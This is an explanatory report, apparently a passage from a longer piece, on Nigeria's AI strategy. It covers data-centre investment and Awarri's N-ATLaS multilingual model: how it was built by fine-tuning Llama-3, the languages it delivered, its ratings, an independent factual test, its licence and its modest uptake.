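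Galaxy Backbone has meanwhile gained other roles. In May 2026 it agreed to give startups subsidised access to its cloud platform, according to TechAfrica News' *GBB Partners ONDI to Deliver Subsidised Sovereign Cloud Services for Nigerian Startups* (2026). A federal cloud policy released in August routes ministries' and agencies' cloud purchases through the company, as the law firm Templars explained.

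Most of the new computing capacity is private. NCAIR counts over $1.6 billion of data-centre investment in the strategy's first two years, but the three projects it gives amounts for total only $507 million. It describes Kasi Cloud's site near Lagos as a 100-megawatt AI data centre, while Techpoint Africa put the first phase, due in April 2026, at 5.5 megawatts. Airtel's data-centre business has received its first shipment of GPUs for another site in Lagos.

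Little of this construction can be attributed to the workshop. Investors have a separate reason to build, because a central bank rule requires banks and payment companies to keep Nigerian payment data on local servers from January 2027 (Anuforo, 2026, *AI revolution*). NCAIR itself cautions that the strategy did not necessarily cause the developments it lists.

Anuforo points out that Nigeria could build large data centres and still depend on foreign cloud platforms for its computing. By October 2026 the government was proposing that African countries pool their computing resources for large-scale AI research, according to *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work* (Whitehead, 2026).

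## What was the multilingual language model, and was it delivered?

Awarri and the ministry released N-ATLaS in September 2025, 17 months after Tijani announced the project at the closing dinner. They delivered part of what he had promised. The text model works in English and three of the five Nigerian languages he had listed, and Awarri made it by adapting a model from Meta.

### The announcement

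Nobody could use a Nigerian model in April 2024, the month data collection started. Nairametrics (2024) reported in a headline that the government had launched one, but in the article Tijani said that it "will be trained". His own post, which BusinessDay quoted, also referred to "the launch of Nigeria's first Multilingual Large Language Model". FMCIDE instead described building the model as an aim.

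Tijani said the model would cover five "low-resource" languages and accented English. Low-resource languages have little digital text or recorded speech for training AI, though some, like Hausa and Yoruba, have many speakers. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, listed the five as Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Ibibio and Pidgin, a creole based on English. It also interviewed Lwasinam Lenham Dilli, a student who needed English sentences with Hausa translations for his final-year project and "couldn't get anything online".

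### Partners and data collection

The ministry named Awarri as the developer, in partnership with NITDA and data.org, and Tijani's post also credited NCAIR. According to CoinGeek, data.org is an initiative of Mastercard and the Rockefeller Foundation to widen access to data. Its role in the project is unclear, since the announcements do not describe a specific contribution and Awarri does not mention it in the acknowledgements for the finished model.

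Awarri gathered data through its website, LangEasy. Users translated English sentences into one of the five languages, according to USAfrica, and could also contribute voice recordings. The team then cleaned, transcribed and labelled the recordings, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people*.

Tijani had said that over 7,000 3MTT fellows would support the work. Three months later, Awarri had engaged just over 500, about 7% of that number (Akintaro, 2024, *Awarri engages 500 3MTT fellows to build Nigeria's Multilingual AI model*). They were working as data collectors (Ranjan, 2024, *Nigeria's Awarri Team Expands to 120 Staff, Pioneers Multilingual AI Model*).

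This was an early count. TechCabal later wrote that thousands of Nigerians had recorded samples with 3MTT's support, but did not say how many of them were fellows. About three weeks before the release, TechCabal's *Nigeria pushes indigenous languages into AI with homegrown LLM* still described more than 7,000 fellows as "expected to contribute". There appears to be no public evidence that the project reached that number.

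The same article reported that the model had $3.5 million in seed funding. This looks like a misreading of the total announced at the workshop, most of which was for GPUs. The model's budget is not public. Tijani acknowledged that donor funding would not last, but asked of government spending, "where is the money going to come from?"

### The choice of Awarri

Silas Adekunle and Eniola Edun founded Awarri in 2019 and opened its AI research lab in 2023. They were better known for games than for language technology. According to BusinessDay, Adekunle had become known for Reach Robotics, which built a four-legged gaming robot called MekaMon, and Edun had started the gaming company Gamr Africa.

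In 2024, the news site Rest of World raised the question of Awarri's inexperience, and other outlets repeated its reporting. People of Color in Tech (2024) cited Rest of World in describing Awarri as a newcomer to AI. Mugglehead repeated a reply from Ehia Erhaboh of the Lagos consulting firm AI in Nigeria: "Awarri is a little-known entity, but so was OpenAI about two years ago".

The comparison with OpenAI is a weak defence of Awarri. The public may not have heard of OpenAI in early 2022, but it had been training large language models for years. A better defence is that few Nigerian companies had any experience of this work, so the ministry would probably have had to choose a newcomer or go abroad. Awarri could also hire quickly, and its team had grown to 120 people by July 2024.

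The ministry's selection process is harder to defend. There appears to be no public explanation of how the ministry chose Awarri or whether other companies could compete. Mugglehead also reported that anonymous investors had financed the startup, which makes it hard for outsiders to check for conflicts of interest.

### How Awarri built N-ATLaS

Tijani presented N-ATLaS on the sidelines of the United Nations General Assembly in New York. It consists of one text model and four speech-recognition models. The text model is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The main technical source is Awarri's model card, *N-ATLaS-LLM*. A model card is a page where developers describe a model and its limits.

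A developer who trains a language model from scratch starts with random parameters. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Most of a model's grammar and factual knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a much smaller collection. Awarri used examples that pair an instruction with a suitable response, to make the model more likely to give similar responses.

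Awarri's collection held about 392 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training a model of this size from scratch usually takes trillions. English had the most examples, about 318,000, and Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba had about 200,000 each.

Fine-tuning was a sensible choice for a small company that had to rent computing power from foreign cloud providers, but it fell short of Tijani's original hope. Shortly before the release, he said he had been "extremely bullish" that Nigeria needed "our own foundational model", which usually means a general model that others can adapt. N-ATLaS is an adaptation of a Meta model, and most of its general knowledge comes from Meta's training.

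Training from scratch is possible at a smaller scale. Whitehead (2026) reported in *Vambo AI Releases MORENA, a 1.5B Open-Weight Model Trained From Scratch* that the South African startup Vambo AI did this for 12 African languages with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. N-ATLaS was also not the first African model for Hausa or Yoruba. Nature Asia describes two others, InkubaLM from South Africa and UlizaLlama from Kenya, that cover both languages but not Igbo.

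For the text data, Awarri started with open datasets and used Google Translate and OpenAI's GPT models to translate material. It also generated examples from Nigerian web sources, including BBC Pidgin and Punch News, and had people check and clean the translations. Machine translation is a cheap way to produce hundreds of thousands of examples, but it can pass its mistakes and unnatural phrasing on to the new model. That risk is especially relevant here because Awarri justified the project by arguing that existing AI handles Nigerian languages poorly.

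Awarri does not say what share of the examples came from machine translation. Its description of the text data doesn't mention LangEasy, although Awarri thanks the site's contributors in the acknowledgements. The sentences that volunteers translated may therefore have contributed only a little to the text model.

According to NCAIR's *Hausa ASR*, Awarri fine-tuned the Hausa speech model from OpenAI's Whisper Small, using public datasets and LangEasy recordings from all six of Nigeria's geopolitical zones. NCAIR's *Nigerian English ASR* describes a model for Nigerian-accented English, also based on Whisper Small. These models turn speech into text but do not answer questions, so a developer who wants a spoken assistant has to connect them to a text model.

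### The languages delivered

| Promised in April 2024 | Text model | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | Yes | Yes |
| Igbo | Yes | Yes |
| Yoruba | Yes | Yes |
| Pidgin | Not listed | Reported, but not listed |
| Ibibio | Not listed | Not listed |
| Accented English | English | Yes |

The ministry was still promising five languages about three weeks before the release. Contributors had recorded Ibibio, Pidgin and Efik, which is related to Ibibio, so the team had at least some speech data for the missing languages.

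After the release, TechCabal reported that the team had "most recently" added a Pidgin model. Neither the model card nor the licence on the same page lists one, and the licence names only four speech models. Awarri may have built a Pidgin model and kept it elsewhere, or the report may have been premature. Sunday Afariogun, Awarri's lead engineer, told TechCabal that many Nigerians speak Pidgin and their own languages fluently but cannot write them. Speech recognition matters more to those people than a text model.

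### Awarri's ratings

Awarri asked people to rate the text model's answers out of five and published these results:

| | English | Hausa | Yoruba | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 1,662 | 140 | 542 | 296 |
| Average score | 4.21 | 3.98 | 2.69 | 3.87 |
| Fluency | 4.30 | 4.23 | 2.71 | 3.89 |
| Coherence | 4.22 | 3.70 | 3.23 | 3.80 |
| Relevance | 4.28 | 3.76 | 2.89 | 3.85 |
| Accuracy | 4.23 | 3.72 | 3.13 | 3.92 |
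| Bias/fairness | 3.18 | 1.11 | 2.23 | 4.01 |
| Usefulness | 4.09 | 5.00 | 4.03 | 3.84 |

The ratings are weak evidence of quality. Awarri gives no scores for another model, not even the original Llama, so the ratings can't show whether fine-tuning improved anything. It also doesn't say how many people took part, what they asked or whether they worked for Awarri. Nearly two-thirds of the evaluations were in English, the language that least needed a new model, and only 140 were in Hausa.

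Some of the scores are also odd. Hausa averaged 5.00 for usefulness, so practically everyone who rated it must have given full marks, which would be surprising across 140 evaluations. Hausa also scored 1.11 for bias and fairness. Awarri lists bias among the model's limitations but does not explain whether a high score means a fairer model or a more biased one. If it means a fairer model, the raters found the Hausa answers extremely useful but badly biased; otherwise, Igbo has the worst bias.

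The Yoruba average is also strange. It is given as 2.69, but the six scores listed under it have a simple mean of 3.04, and five of them are higher than 2.69. Awarri may have weighted the scores, or different evaluations may have covered different qualities. The poor Yoruba result is probably still worth taking seriously, because a developer has little reason to make its own product look worse.

Awarri also told TechCabal that its models achieved over 80% accuracy across the supported languages. It did not say what test this came from.

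### An independent test

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative outside test of N-ATLaS. Researchers from Amazon Web Services and Obafemi Awolowo University wrote 100 questions about Nigeria's population and health, such as what the national fertility rate is, and put each one to eight models in five languages. One of the eight, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, also graded all the answers against official statistics. The table shows the percentage correct for five of the models.

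| Model | Parameters | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-ATLaS | 8 billion | 15 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| AfroLlama-V1 | 8 billion | 11 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 | Undisclosed | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |

N-ATLaS did poorly, as did the other models tested. Its average across the four Nigerian languages was about the same as that of Qwen3, a Chinese model roughly thirty times its size. It beat Qwen3 and the French model Mistral Large 3 in Hausa and Yoruba but trailed both in English, as one would hope from a model trained on Nigerian languages. With 100 questions, however, gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

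OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did much better on facts about Nigeria in every language, including Yoruba. Afariogun had argued that ChatGPT can attempt Yoruba, "but not as a Nigerian would". He was talking about how natural the language is, which this test did not measure.

N-ATLaS was weakest in Igbo, although Awarri's raters had preferred its Igbo to its Yoruba. Afolabi and colleagues concluded that equal training data and better-rated fluency had not led to better factual recall.

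The team did not test the original Llama-3 8B, so N-ATLaS's scores can't isolate the effect of Awarri's fine-tuning. The test is also weak evidence of how well the model translates or holds a conversation, because 81 of the 100 questions came from a single survey report. The low scores still matter for a public information service. The team suggests letting models look up official tables rather than rely on memory.

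Groups other than Awarri have also built speech models for Nigerian languages. *Sometin Beta Pass Notin* (2026) introduced two that cover Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Nigerian English and Pidgin, so Pidgin speech recognition was feasible by May 2026.

### The licence

The ministry called N-ATLaS "open-source" in *Nigeria Launches Landmark AI Model Powered by Awarri* (FMCIDE, 2025). Anyone who shares their contact details and accepts the terms can download the model, modify it and pass it on. But a project with more than 1,000 active users in any 30-day period needs a commercial licence from Awarri in partnership with the ministry. The terms don't give a price for this licence. Anyone who renames the model must add "Powered by Awarri".

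TechCabal described the limit as "not unusual in the open-source world", but it would fail the Open Source Initiative's standard definition of open source, which forbids restrictions on who may use software or for what purpose. "Open-weight" is a better label, because people can download the trained parameters but not everything used to train the model. In October 2025, NCAIR's page on Hugging Face, which hosts the model, had no public datasets.

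The limit is low enough to affect ordinary projects. Bilesanmi Faruk of the education startup Lena was building the Yoruba and accented-English speech models into an offline learning app, and told TechCabal that this "opens up the next 100 million learners". The standard terms would limit him to 1,000 learners. He would also have to deal with the speech models' known lower accuracy with children's voices.

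Volunteers and fellows supplied recordings for models that Awarri can license commercially. The terms say only that all training data was public or "government-approved for use". This doesn't show that contributors agreed to commercial use or would receive a share of the income. Michael Michie, co-founder of Everse Technology Africa, told Context that African countries had no laws on consent, privacy or compensation when developers collect language data. He overstated the gap on privacy and consent, because Nigeria already had its Data Protection Act, but his point about compensation is relevant to these contributors.

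### Use in 2026

N-ATLaS had no app for the general public at its release. Afariogun said the first version was for developers, who would build products on it.

In July 2026, Adekunle said that about 5,000 developers had come to N-ATLaS since its launch (Nnamani, 2026, *FG, partners unveil pan-African AI platform to promote indigenous languages*). The figure is Awarri's own, and he did not explain how the company counted them. In August 2026, the text model's page showed 259 downloads over the previous month and 18 small applications hosted on the same site. The Hausa speech model had 589 downloads in one month. These numbers could fit with 5,000 developers if many tried the models soon after the release, but continuing interest seems modest. There appears to be no public record of a large service running on N-ATLaS.

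The text model was also still at version 1.0 in August 2026, eleven months after its release. Awarri's plans had included adding languages, working on bias and improving the model in every language.

The ministry has instead extended the project to other countries. In July 2026 it joined the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia and Togo in launching ATLAS Umoja, through which they plan to share data and expertise on African languages. GSMA (2026), the mobile industry's trade body and a partner in the initiative, described it as a complement to national AI programmes. The launch statement did not include a new model or a date for one.
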